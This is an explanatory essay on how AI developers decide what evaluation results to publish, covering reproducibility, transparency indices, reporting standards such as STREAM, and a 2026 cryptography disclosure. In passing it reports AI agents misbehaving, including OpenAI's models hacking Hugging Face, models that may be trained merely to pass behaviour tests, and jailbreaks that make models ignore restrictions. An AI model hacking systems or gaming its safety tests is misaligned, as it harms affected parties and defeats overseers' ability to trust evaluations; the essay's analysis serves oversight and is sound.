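# Why AI developers publish or withhold evaluation results, and what outsiders can check

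## What developers test, what they publish and what outsiders can repeat

AI developers, the companies that train large models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, test those models before and after release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, run under stated conditions and scored. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs a kind of task, such as writing software or solving science problems. Risk evaluations measure whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it, often by measuring a dangerous capability, such as skill at troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. Developers publish some results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), a document that accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. Customers, investors and regulators rely on these results, but a system card rarely includes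 everything an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

### From a task file to a percentage

For example, a developer that wants to measure how well a new model repairs faulty software might have its engineers write 100 small repair jobs. One job might include a short program that calculates delivery dates, an instruction ("this function gives the wrong date in leap years; fix it") and a set of checks hidden from the model. The checks run the repaired program on dates for which the engineers already know the answer.

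Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a set of terms for tests of this kind. A task is the job to be done, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the code that scores the attempt. A transcript is the complete record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning and every tool it used.

A language model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so the engineers test it inside a harness. This is software that gives the model its instructions, lets it read and edit files, stores notes from earlier steps and stops the attempt after a set time, such as thirty minutes. Anthropic reports that the harness's design substantially affects how well models do in long coding jobs. Before the run that counts, the engineers also do elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools and time limits to get the model's best performance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network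 of government bodies that work on AI testing, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance on running automated evaluations, along with writing the evaluation code, tracking the results and debugging.

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so the engineers let it try each of the 100 tasks four times. The grader passes 248 of the 400 attempts, so a single attempt works 62% of the time. The model solves 78% of the tasks at least once, which measures whether it can do the job at all, and 45% on all four attempts, which measures whether a user can rely on it. All three percentages correctly summarize the same transcripts, but the developer reports only the second in the system card, as "Code repair: 78%".

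### Five states of an evaluation

People who argue about transparency often treat the following statements as if they came to the same thing:

1. The developer ran the test.
2. The developer disclosed the result.
3. The developer described the method.
4. Outsiders can repeat the test.
5. Outsiders have repeated it.

The code-repair test can stop at any of these points. If the 78% never appears in the system card, an outsider can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and withheld the result. Many runs go unpublished for routine reasons. The engineers may have been debugging the grader, or comparing checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) to decide which to keep. Other runs go unpublished because the score was embarrassing or the result was sensitive, and outsiders can't distinguish these from the routine cases.

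Suppose instead that the card gives only the 78%. The result is public, but a reader who takes it for the success rate of a single attempt will overestimate the model by 16 points. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) ask developers to tie every score to a named benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), a metric and the prompts used. They filled in their own template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and six of the eleven capability scores they listed had no metric. One of the six was a score of 21.3 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, with no indication of what the figure counted.

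A developer can describe some tests more fully than others in the same report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM, a reporting checklist, to assess developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model partly or fully met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

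Outsiders may be unable to rerun a test even when it is described well. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes that evaluators explain at least the purpose of a measurement, what they measured and how, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. The developer in the example could do all of this in two pages and still withhold the 100 task files, the grader and the harness. A test is externally reproducible only when outsiders have the code, the prompts and access to the model. Even when the code and prompts are public, outsiders may lack access to the tested model, because the developer may have tested a checkpoint that differs from the version it sells or may have since withdrawn the model. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, runs a family of public leaderboards called HELM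 on open-source code and publishes every request to the models and every response, so anyone can check the answers behind a score.

A score can be reproducible and still misleading. If the leap-year program and its repair were in the model's training data, the model may be reproducing a memorized fix rather than working it out. This problem is called train-test overlap, or contamination. An outsider who reruns a contaminated test with the original code will get 78% again, without learning how much the overlap affected the score. Measuring the overlap requires comparing the test with the training data, which in most cases only the developer has.

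In practice, evaluations are rarely repeated. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. They also looked for the minimum settings needed for a rerun, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the results they checked. For the 180 pairs that both a developer and an outside tester had reported, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

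That zero probably overstates the case, because the collection draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, and could easily have missed a setting that a developer mentioned deep in a long document. The near-absence of second reports is harder to dismiss, and it matters because organisations often report different scores for the same measure. Of 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported on the same measure, 94 diverged by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues set. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing the settings.

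### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main source of figures on how much individual companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities use it to score AI developers each year. (A foundation model is a large general model on which other products build.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators range from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers, and nine of them concern evaluations.

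Seven of the companies wrote their own reports for the Index. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two members of the team then independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. The companies could then object, make corrections or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The final scores therefore include credit for information that companies added at this stage. Stanford CRFM, which houses the Index, has partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies scored. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and state that they did not affect the scoring.

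In the 2025 edition, a company gets the point for reproducibility only if it has released the code and prompts for the evaluation; a thorough written description is not enough.

| What the company tested | Disclosed its evaluations | Made them reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Effect of safeguards | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Twelve companies disclosed capability evaluations. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, was the only one that did not. Only AI21 Labs and IBM made their evaluations reproducible. No company disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, so readers had to trust that the models had not seen the questions during training.

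Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported risk evaluations when they released their models. IBM, for example, listed a score for each of seven kinds of harm on a named test, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information. Only IBM released what others would need to repeat its risk tests. Those four companies and Amazon named the third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test the model or review the evidence) they had contracted to assess risk. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between twelve companies and four to commercial incentives.

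Both companies that met the standard for capabilities also let anyone download their models, which gives outsiders a fixed copy to test. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta do too, but none of them released reproducible evaluations, and neither did Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. In the code-repair example, a reader of most of these companies' documents in 2025 would have found the 78% result but not the means to reproduce it.

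To score on risk evaluation in the Index, a company had to test before release and publish the results at the time of release, so one that published a month late got the same zero as one that never tested. The Index records only what companies disclosed and what they made it possible to repeat, so it has no information on tests that a company ran but did not disclose, or on whether anyone has used the code that IBM and AI21 Labs released.

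The counts are also dated, because they describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4, all of which have had successors. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no later edition of the Index. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) have republished the same edition as a journal article, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, still gives the 2025 decline as its most recent finding on transparency.

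### What the fall in the average score can bear

That decline is the best-known result of the Index. The mean score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. But only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The researchers also made the requirements stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as loose as "text generation", whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

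The mean also fell because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time, with scores between 14 and 32. Based on individual scores, the mean for the nine companies present in both years fell from about 55 in 2024 to about 49 in 2025, a drop of about six points, compared with seventeen in the headline figures. Seven of the nine scored lower, Mistral and Meta by far the most, while IBM and Writer scored considerably higher.

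Companies also became less willing to cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary on the project's website, 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. This can affect scores because a company that writes its own report can release facts that researchers could not find by searching. The reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as high on average, though companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive to begin with.

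Some developers stopped disclosing information they had previously published. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped stating the size of its training data. It is therefore fair to conclude that several large developers became less open about how they build their models. But the mean score is not good evidence that they published less about their tests, because 91 of the 100 points do not concern evaluations. Wan and colleagues also describe the earlier standard for reproducibility as unclear, so a company could have lost the reproducibility point in 2025 without withdrawing any files.

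People disagree about how much of the missing material developers should disclose. Some argue that developers should keep certain results and many details private, because a published test can help attackers or competitors and loses its value once future models have trained on it. Others answer that outsiders have to take a score on trust if they can't check it, so developers should publish enough for them to judge the test and, where possible, repeat it. There is also a case for keeping the details confidential but giving trusted third-party evaluators enough access to examine them on the public's behalf.

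## The case for keeping results or details private

When a developer publishes a test, anyone can get it, including criminals, rival companies and the firms that gather web pages to train new models, and the developer can't take it back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding material: some safety information "could be useful to malicious actors", and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Developers may also worry that future models will train on the questions, that a plaintiff will cite a bad result in court, or that a test is too rough to justify publishing its results.

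These concerns justify withholding some things more than others. A developer can withhold the test items and answers, the prompts and methods, the score, or the fact that it ran the test at all. In the code-repair example, the worry that future models will train on the 100 tasks is a good reason to hide the task files, but not the 78% score.

| Concern | What it supports withholding | What the developer can still publish |
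|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use the material | Hazardous questions and answers; prompts that defeat safeguards | The score; how the engineers built and checked the test |
| Future models could train on the questions | Most of the questions and answers | The score, the settings and a sample of questions |
| Rivals could learn from the results | Compute, training methods, scores of checkpoints and unreleased models | The released model's scores |
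| A plaintiff could cite the result | Very little | The score and the fact of the test |
| The test is unreliable | The score, until the engineers fix the test | The fact of the test and what is wrong with it |

### What the Canadian guidance would withhold

ISED, the department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, asks evaluators, including developers, to be as open as they can by default. But it says they may need to withhold datasets with dangerous content, findings about how to defeat a model's safeguards, and test sets that later models could train on.

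How much detail to share depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand a result, but not enough to create much risk of misuse. Governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls. The model's developer may need everything, including the weaknesses, because it has to fix them. If an outside tester found a prompt that made a model explain how to produce a poison, the tester would send the prompt to the developer, might share it securely with a government institute, and would tell the public only that the safeguard failed and how often.

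The guidance is not legally binding, and it leaves each evaluator to decide what is too sensitive to publish. Developers also have reasons for withholding information that ISED doesn't list, including trade secrets and lawsuits. For uncertain results, ISED advises evaluators to explain the uncertainty to readers rather than hide the results.

### Test material that could help an attacker

To test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, engineers need the questions a weapon-maker would ask and correct answers to grade against. The answer key is therefore a set of instructions that experts have checked. Tests of safeguards carry a similar risk because they often use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can try it on the live product the same day. ISED likens full publication of such tests to handing the public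 "a step-by-step adversarial playbook".

ISED recommends publishing an account of how evaluators created and validated a hazardous dataset instead of the dataset itself, with some descriptive data and possibly invented examples. For misuse tests, it also advises withholding any feature of the metrics or protocol that could help an attacker. But readers who can't see the questions or the full protocol will struggle to judge whether the test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous skill.

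The score is much safer to publish than the questions, since nobody can build anything from knowing that a model answered 60% of them correctly. A developer can also disclose a dangerous capability without giving the public access to it. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI's label for a serious level of risk. The company said only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

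A high score can help an attacker choose which model to misuse or steal. This matters little for a released model, which attackers can try themselves, but it matters more for an unreleased one. The developer of an unreleased model can still report that it crossed a threshold and leave out the details.

### Questions that leak into training data

Once someone posts a test on the web, developers may train later models on it, which contaminates those models' scores. Some evaluators add a canary string to the test file, a unique run of characters that lets developers filter the file out of training data and lets others check whether a model has seen it. The string doesn't protect questions that people copy into forum posts and papers without it. Developers can also use a published test to generate many similar practice questions. ISED concludes that evaluators can reduce the risk substantially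 only by withholding a large share of the test, though how large is still under debate.

Keeping some tasks private also helps a developer detect whether a model has trained on the public ones. Suppose the developer in the code-repair example publishes 30 of its 100 tasks and keeps 70 private. A year later, a new model solves 27 of the public tasks (90%) and 49 of the private ones (70%). If the two sets were equally hard, chance would seldom produce a gap that wide, and the most likely explanation is that the model had trained on the public tasks. The developer can publish both percentages without revealing any private tasks.

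But keeping a test private doesn't stop the developer's own engineers from tuning the next model until it does well on those 70 tasks. ISED therefore considers impartial third parties well suited to keeping private test sets. Developers who cite contamination as a reason for secrecy could also start publishing how much their tests overlap with their training data, which would show whether the secrecy had worked.

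### Information that would help rivals

Publishing detailed results can help a developer's competitors. A developer may test a dozen checkpoints during training, and comparing their scores with the computing power used up to each point shows how much the model improved with each increase in computing. Rivals can learn which training method to adopt from a test that compares two, and what to avoid from a failed experiment. The scores of an unreleased model also reveal how quickly a company is advancing. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redactions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models: the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

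If competition leads developers to move faster than they can make their models safe, a disclosure that speeds up a competitor could harm the public as well as the company. That is a serious reason to withhold training methods, compute figures and the scores of successive checkpoints, but a poor reason to withhold a finished product's score, because a rival can buy access to the model and test it. The code for an evaluation harness may also be valuable, but the developer can usually describe the tools and time limits without releasing it.

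Developers decide which of their own material to label "commercially sensitive", and a reader who sees only the label can't tell whether it covers a trade secret or something embarrassing. Someone who has seen the text can tell, as METR (2026) did for five redactions in an earlier Anthropic report. Disclosure also doesn't always ruin a business. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. However, IBM has less to lose because it isn't competing to build the most capable model.

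### Legal exposure from a documented danger

If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model and releases the model anyway, the test result is a record of what the developer knew. If someone later uses the model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can cite the test to argue that the company should have foreseen the harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company against publishing the score, or even mentioning the test. The same legal risk gives a company a reason not to run the test at all.

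Developers seldom, if ever, publicly cite legal risk as a reason for withholding results, so it is hard to know how often it determines what they publish. It is a weak argument for secrecy because US courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. An unpublished result may come out in a lawsuit anyway, and the company will then have to explain why it withheld it. Companies that sell shares to the public also face claims from investors if they conceal a serious risk. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing when it announced Astra's "critical" rating.

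Two other admissions show that companies sometimes publish damaging facts despite the legal risk. After its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI conceded in its own account that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where it collects human feedback, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. These cases can't show how often companies withhold such facts, since only the published cases are visible.

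### Tests that are not ready

One reason to withhold a result is that it may be unreliable. Developers often finish tests in a hurry before a launch. The grader may reject correct answers, or the engineers may have had two days to draw out the model's abilities when they needed two weeks. Readers can't tell from a table which scores are wrong, and they will use them to rank models. In risk evaluations, these errors can be dangerous. If the engineers didn't try hard enough to draw out a harmful skill, a low score will reassure people who ought to be worried, and they might be better off with no score.

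A confidence interval is an easy way to express some of this uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, is 74% to 89%. For a model that scores 87%, the interval is about 79% to 92%, so the test gives little reason to think the second model is better. For the 78% score in the code-repair example, the interval is about 69% to 85%, and the engineers would need roughly 400 tasks instead of 100 to halve its width. A developer can answer the objection that the test was small by publishing the interval beside the score.

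A faulty grader or weak elicitation pushes the score in one direction however many tasks there are, so a confidence interval doesn't correct for it. ISED suggests that humans check a sample of the automated grades and that evaluators report how much they checked. If the fault is serious, the developer has good reason to withhold the score while it fixes the test. It can still say that it ran the test and explain why it doesn't trust the result. Otherwise, it could call any test that the model failed "immature". Engineers can guard against this by writing down, before the run, what would make them discard the score.

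### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much to publish about results that were themselves dangerous. Much of the encryption that protects websites, payments and messages depends on mathematical problems that conventional computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore issued post-quantum standards based on other mathematics, and organisations have been adopting them slowly.

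Most tests of dangerous abilities contain hazardous questions, so the developer can withhold the questions and publish the result. In cryptography the questions are harmless, because anyone can ask a model to look for a flaw in RSA, but a correct answer is dangerous. A developer whose model finds a real flaw has to decide how much of the result to reveal.

A developer can publish a discovery when it threatens nothing in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, details two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected a system in production. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

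The companies handled other findings in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had been in talks with the US government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them agreed. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three had agreed, and that Anthropic's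 work had been on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November.

The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA and two other government offices announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not name the systems. On the same day, it told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

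OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account on December 5. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that:

- their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards;
- they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when;
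- they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner.

The companies also said they had limited access to the findings, had tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they didn't name any algorithms. So the public knows that the tests took place and roughly what the companies found, but can't check the findings or, without the dates, whether the companies reported them "promptly".

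There has been some outside confirmation. The NSA briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (as quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His statement is better evidence than the companies' word alone, but it doesn't settle whether British experts worked through the mathematics or relied on the briefing. If an attack runs in practice, the finder can easily demonstrate it without revealing the method, by recovering a secret key that someone else has chosen. If the attack would need far more computing power than anyone has yet spent on it, the finder can't do this, and experts have to read the argument.

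The companies defended their testing by citing Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries, but not slowing the research that leads to them. Goldwasser argues that when a finding threatens systems in use, people need time to assess it and replace what is weak, and that AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers should coordinate. But cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open research in which experts tried to break each other's systems. Mathematical discoveries also can't be kept inside one country or a few companies, so if careful researchers pause, others can still find the same flaws. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, though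 the argument doesn't depend on it.

That argument supports the companies' decision to withhold their methods, but it doesn't fit well with the pause that Reuters' sources described. It also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time, because if other laboratories can reach the same results, withholding them does little more than allow time for repairs.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), written the day before the companies' statement, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that NIST had named no algorithms and that the experts who knew the details were, as far as Soghoian understood, sworn to secrecy. Others had to guess which algorithms were affected. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed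 on a source's claim that a common elliptic curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers may use even for an attack that nobody can yet carry out. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Meanwhile, the price of Bitcoin plunged, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending*. Soghoian mainly feared that encryption would be replaced in a rush across the economy, which would cost more than a planned replacement and could knock important systems offline.

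The attempt to hide the algorithms may not have worked. The NSA had to tell operators what to remove, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's list included some encryption methods widely used on websites. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the listed methods that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. If a careful reader could work this out within days, a foreign intelligence agency could too. In that case, naming the affected systems would have given attackers little new information and helped everyone else decide what to replace first.

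The case for hiding the methods is much stronger. An attacker who knows that P-256 has a weakness still has to find it, which may take a very capable model and a lot of computing power, while defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing how the attack works. This case weakens as systems switch, because once few of them use the old encryption, publishing the methods would mainly endanger old messages that someone had intercepted and stored, and would let cryptographers check the result. The companies have not said whether or when they will publish.

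## The case for publishing enough for others to check

When a developer withholds its evidence, everyone else has to rely on its judgment as well as its honesty. A developer can report every score truthfully and still have picked an easy test, prompted the model badly or drawn too reassuring a conclusion. Outsiders may notice such mistakes sooner than the people who made them, but only if they can see how the developer tested the model and reached its conclusion.

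In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes this argument about loss of control, the risk that AI systems will act against people's wishes in ways that people can't stop. Cotra works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity. After a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, many people proposed that third-party evaluators should verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature because the claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a test of its behaviour, the company may just have trained it to do well on such tests.

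Cotra expects that keeping the risk low will eventually require technical standards that every company has to follow. Nobody can write good standards without knowing what companies do now and how well it works. So companies should publish far more evidence, and third-party evaluators, like scientists, should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

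Cotra sees three benefits in publishing enough for others to check, one of which is that rival companies would learn from each other. If a company describes in enough detail how it monitors its agents, another company's safety team can try the method on its own models. Cotra reports that programmes for sharing such details privately have proved very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Researchers at AI companies already read each other's system cards for practical ideas, but the cards seldom go into enough detail.

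The worry that disclosure speeds up competitors weighs against this benefit. A description of how a company monitors its agents probably does little to help a rival train a stronger model, so the developer can publish it with little risk. It is harder to decide whether to publish how the company trained its model to behave well, because some of the same techniques may also make a model more capable.

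Publication would also bring scientists outside AI companies into the discussion of standards. They now know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less from moving fast than the companies' employees do. Cotra thinks the industry would strike a different balance between safety and speed if these scientists took part.

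Finally, publishing enough detail would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spent a month inside a company and published only a verdict, outsiders couldn't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and companies would have a reason to hire the most lenient evaluator they could find.

Cotra accepts that nobody can publish everything, because evaluators have limited time and have to negotiate redactions that protect companies' intellectual property. For example, METR published a methods appendix for its report on the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still believes that a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can. This is a lower standard than reproducibility, because outsiders can dispute METR's interpretation of the evidence but can't rerun the analysis to see whether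 different prompts would have produced different findings.

### One test, reported in two ways

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in detail what a developer should publish so that others can judge a test of chemical or biological skills. They drafted the standard with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting all of it. Some criteria are alternatives (one set applies if people grade the answers, another if a model does), so at most 23 apply to a single test. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark designers' own paper.

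Suppose a developer gives its new model 120 questions about why a laboratory procedure with a virus went wrong. Its system card might contain only two sentences on the test: "The model scored 54% on our laboratory troubleshooting test. We conclude that it does not pose a serious biological risk." Under STREAM, this report would earn at most half a point, for stating a score. The table shows what the developer could report about the same run if it followed STREAM.

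| Group of criteria | What readers need to know | What the fuller report would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test bears on, and which scores would be reassuring | The test measures whether the model could coach someone with an undergraduate science degree through work that normally takes a specialist. Before the run, the developer decided that a score below 40% would be strong evidence that it couldn't. The report prints one question of typical difficulty, with the name of the virus removed. |
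| Construction and grading | How many questions there were, who wrote the answers and who marked them | There were 120 short-answer questions, worth one point each. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. A second AI model marked the answers, using a prompt that the report prints, and agreed with human experts on 93% of a random sample. |
| Elicitation | Which version the engineers tested, with which safeguards, and how hard they tried | The engineers tested the released model with its filters switched off, and it refused no questions. They spent three weeks improving the prompts, gave the model web search and allowed two minutes per answer. |
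| Performance | How much the score varies | The model averaged 54% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 62%. Its best run scored 59%. Without web search it averaged 47%. |
| Baseline | How well people do | Fifteen virologists, hired through a professional network, averaged 41% on the same questions. They had a full day, web access without AI tools, and a bonus for high scores. |
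| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind | The model may have the skill, so the developer will keep its strictest filters on. A score below 40% would have led to lighter ones, a rule the developer had lodged with a government institute beforehand. The team had two weeks to study the results. One adviser thought the questions too academic. The developer expects its next model to pass 65%. |

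Both reports give the same score, 54%, which looks mediocre in the short one. The fuller report shows that the model beat the specialists by 13 points, and that even the bottom of the score's confidence interval is above the level the developer had called reassuring. A reader of the fuller report could reject the short one's conclusion without access to the model, the questions or the code. Much of the value of publication comes from this kind of checking, which takes far less work than repeating a test.

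Writing the fuller report would not take long. McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers for every criterion and found that many took only a few sentences. The evaluation work itself can be expensive, because specialists charge high fees. STREAM therefore lets a developer explain why it has no human scores and offer another comparison, such as an expert panel's view of which scores would be worrying.

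The standard also lets a developer withhold details that could help an attacker. The report loses no points for the omission if the developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

### How three system cards compared with STREAM

In October 2025, three researchers who had helped write STREAM used it to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, because they were among the most detailed available. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes the procedure. For most tests, two researchers separately judged the report against each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one made the initial assessment of Google's report, for lack of time. All three then met to settle disagreements,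 occasionally by majority vote, and sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

Across all their tests, the three companies' reports together met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and eight of those in full. No single test came close to that. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 criteria at least in part, and Google's met 5 of 19. For versions of the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by including what the others had published.

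None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria for any test. The researchers drew attention to three of these gaps:

- **Examples of test material.** No report printed a sample question. Anthropic's included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these asked the model to recall facts or to plan and reason.
- **Elicitation conditions.** No report described in full how the engineers had prompted the model, what tools they had given it and how much computing time they had allowed. Readers therefore couldn't judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak attempt.
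- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but did not state how the results would have had to combine for it to declare a higher risk.

Concerns about attackers, contamination and rivals may explain the first two omissions, but they don't justify withholding everything. A single question with its sensitive parts blacked out reveals very little, and OpenAI published questions in that form in 2024. A security reason for the third omission is harder to think of, though a company that weighs all its evidence together may struggle to specify a rule in advance.

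Google's report left out human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better but not how it compared with experts. When the researchers added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, however, because the experts took a harder version of that test.

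The researchers applied their own standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. Three unusually detailed reports also can't represent the industry. The companies published all three before STREAM existed, so the scores describe the companies' habits at the time rather than their response to the standard.

### Tests that never reach the report

STREAM assesses only the tests that a report includes. Suppose the developer in the virology example had tested four checkpoints and reported only the one that scored 38%, just below the reassuring level. To earn full marks, it would have to state that this checkpoint was not the released model and estimate how much the two differed, but it could leave out the other three scores. A developer could also document five tests thoroughly and omit a sixth.

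EvalCards, a template from Dhar and colleagues, tries to make developers answer for more than the tests they choose to describe. It has space for risk assessments by third parties, with the evaluator's name and a link to the report. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to publish a procedure for challenging a result, which would name the team that must respond, set a deadline and lead to corrections when a complaint proves right. Their card for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, exposed gaps. All nine capability scores had a metric, but the only safety score, 80.6, had none, and the space for third-party assessments was empty.

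Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, consist of an online platform and a longer checklist. The platform gathers published results automatically and shows readers which details are missing. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the information the platform looks for was available. The checklist draws on 730 recommendations from 52 publications, and its section on transparency includes questions that STREAM doesn't ask:

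- Did anyone run the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results?
- What legal or strategic restrictions limited publication, and how did the developer deal with the risk of selective reporting?
- Did the developer use a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of an unpublished test plan?

It also asks, as STREAM does, whether the reported results come from a different version of the model than the one released. A developer may test a checkpoint in March, train it for another month and release it in May. The extra training can add abilities that the March test could not have found.

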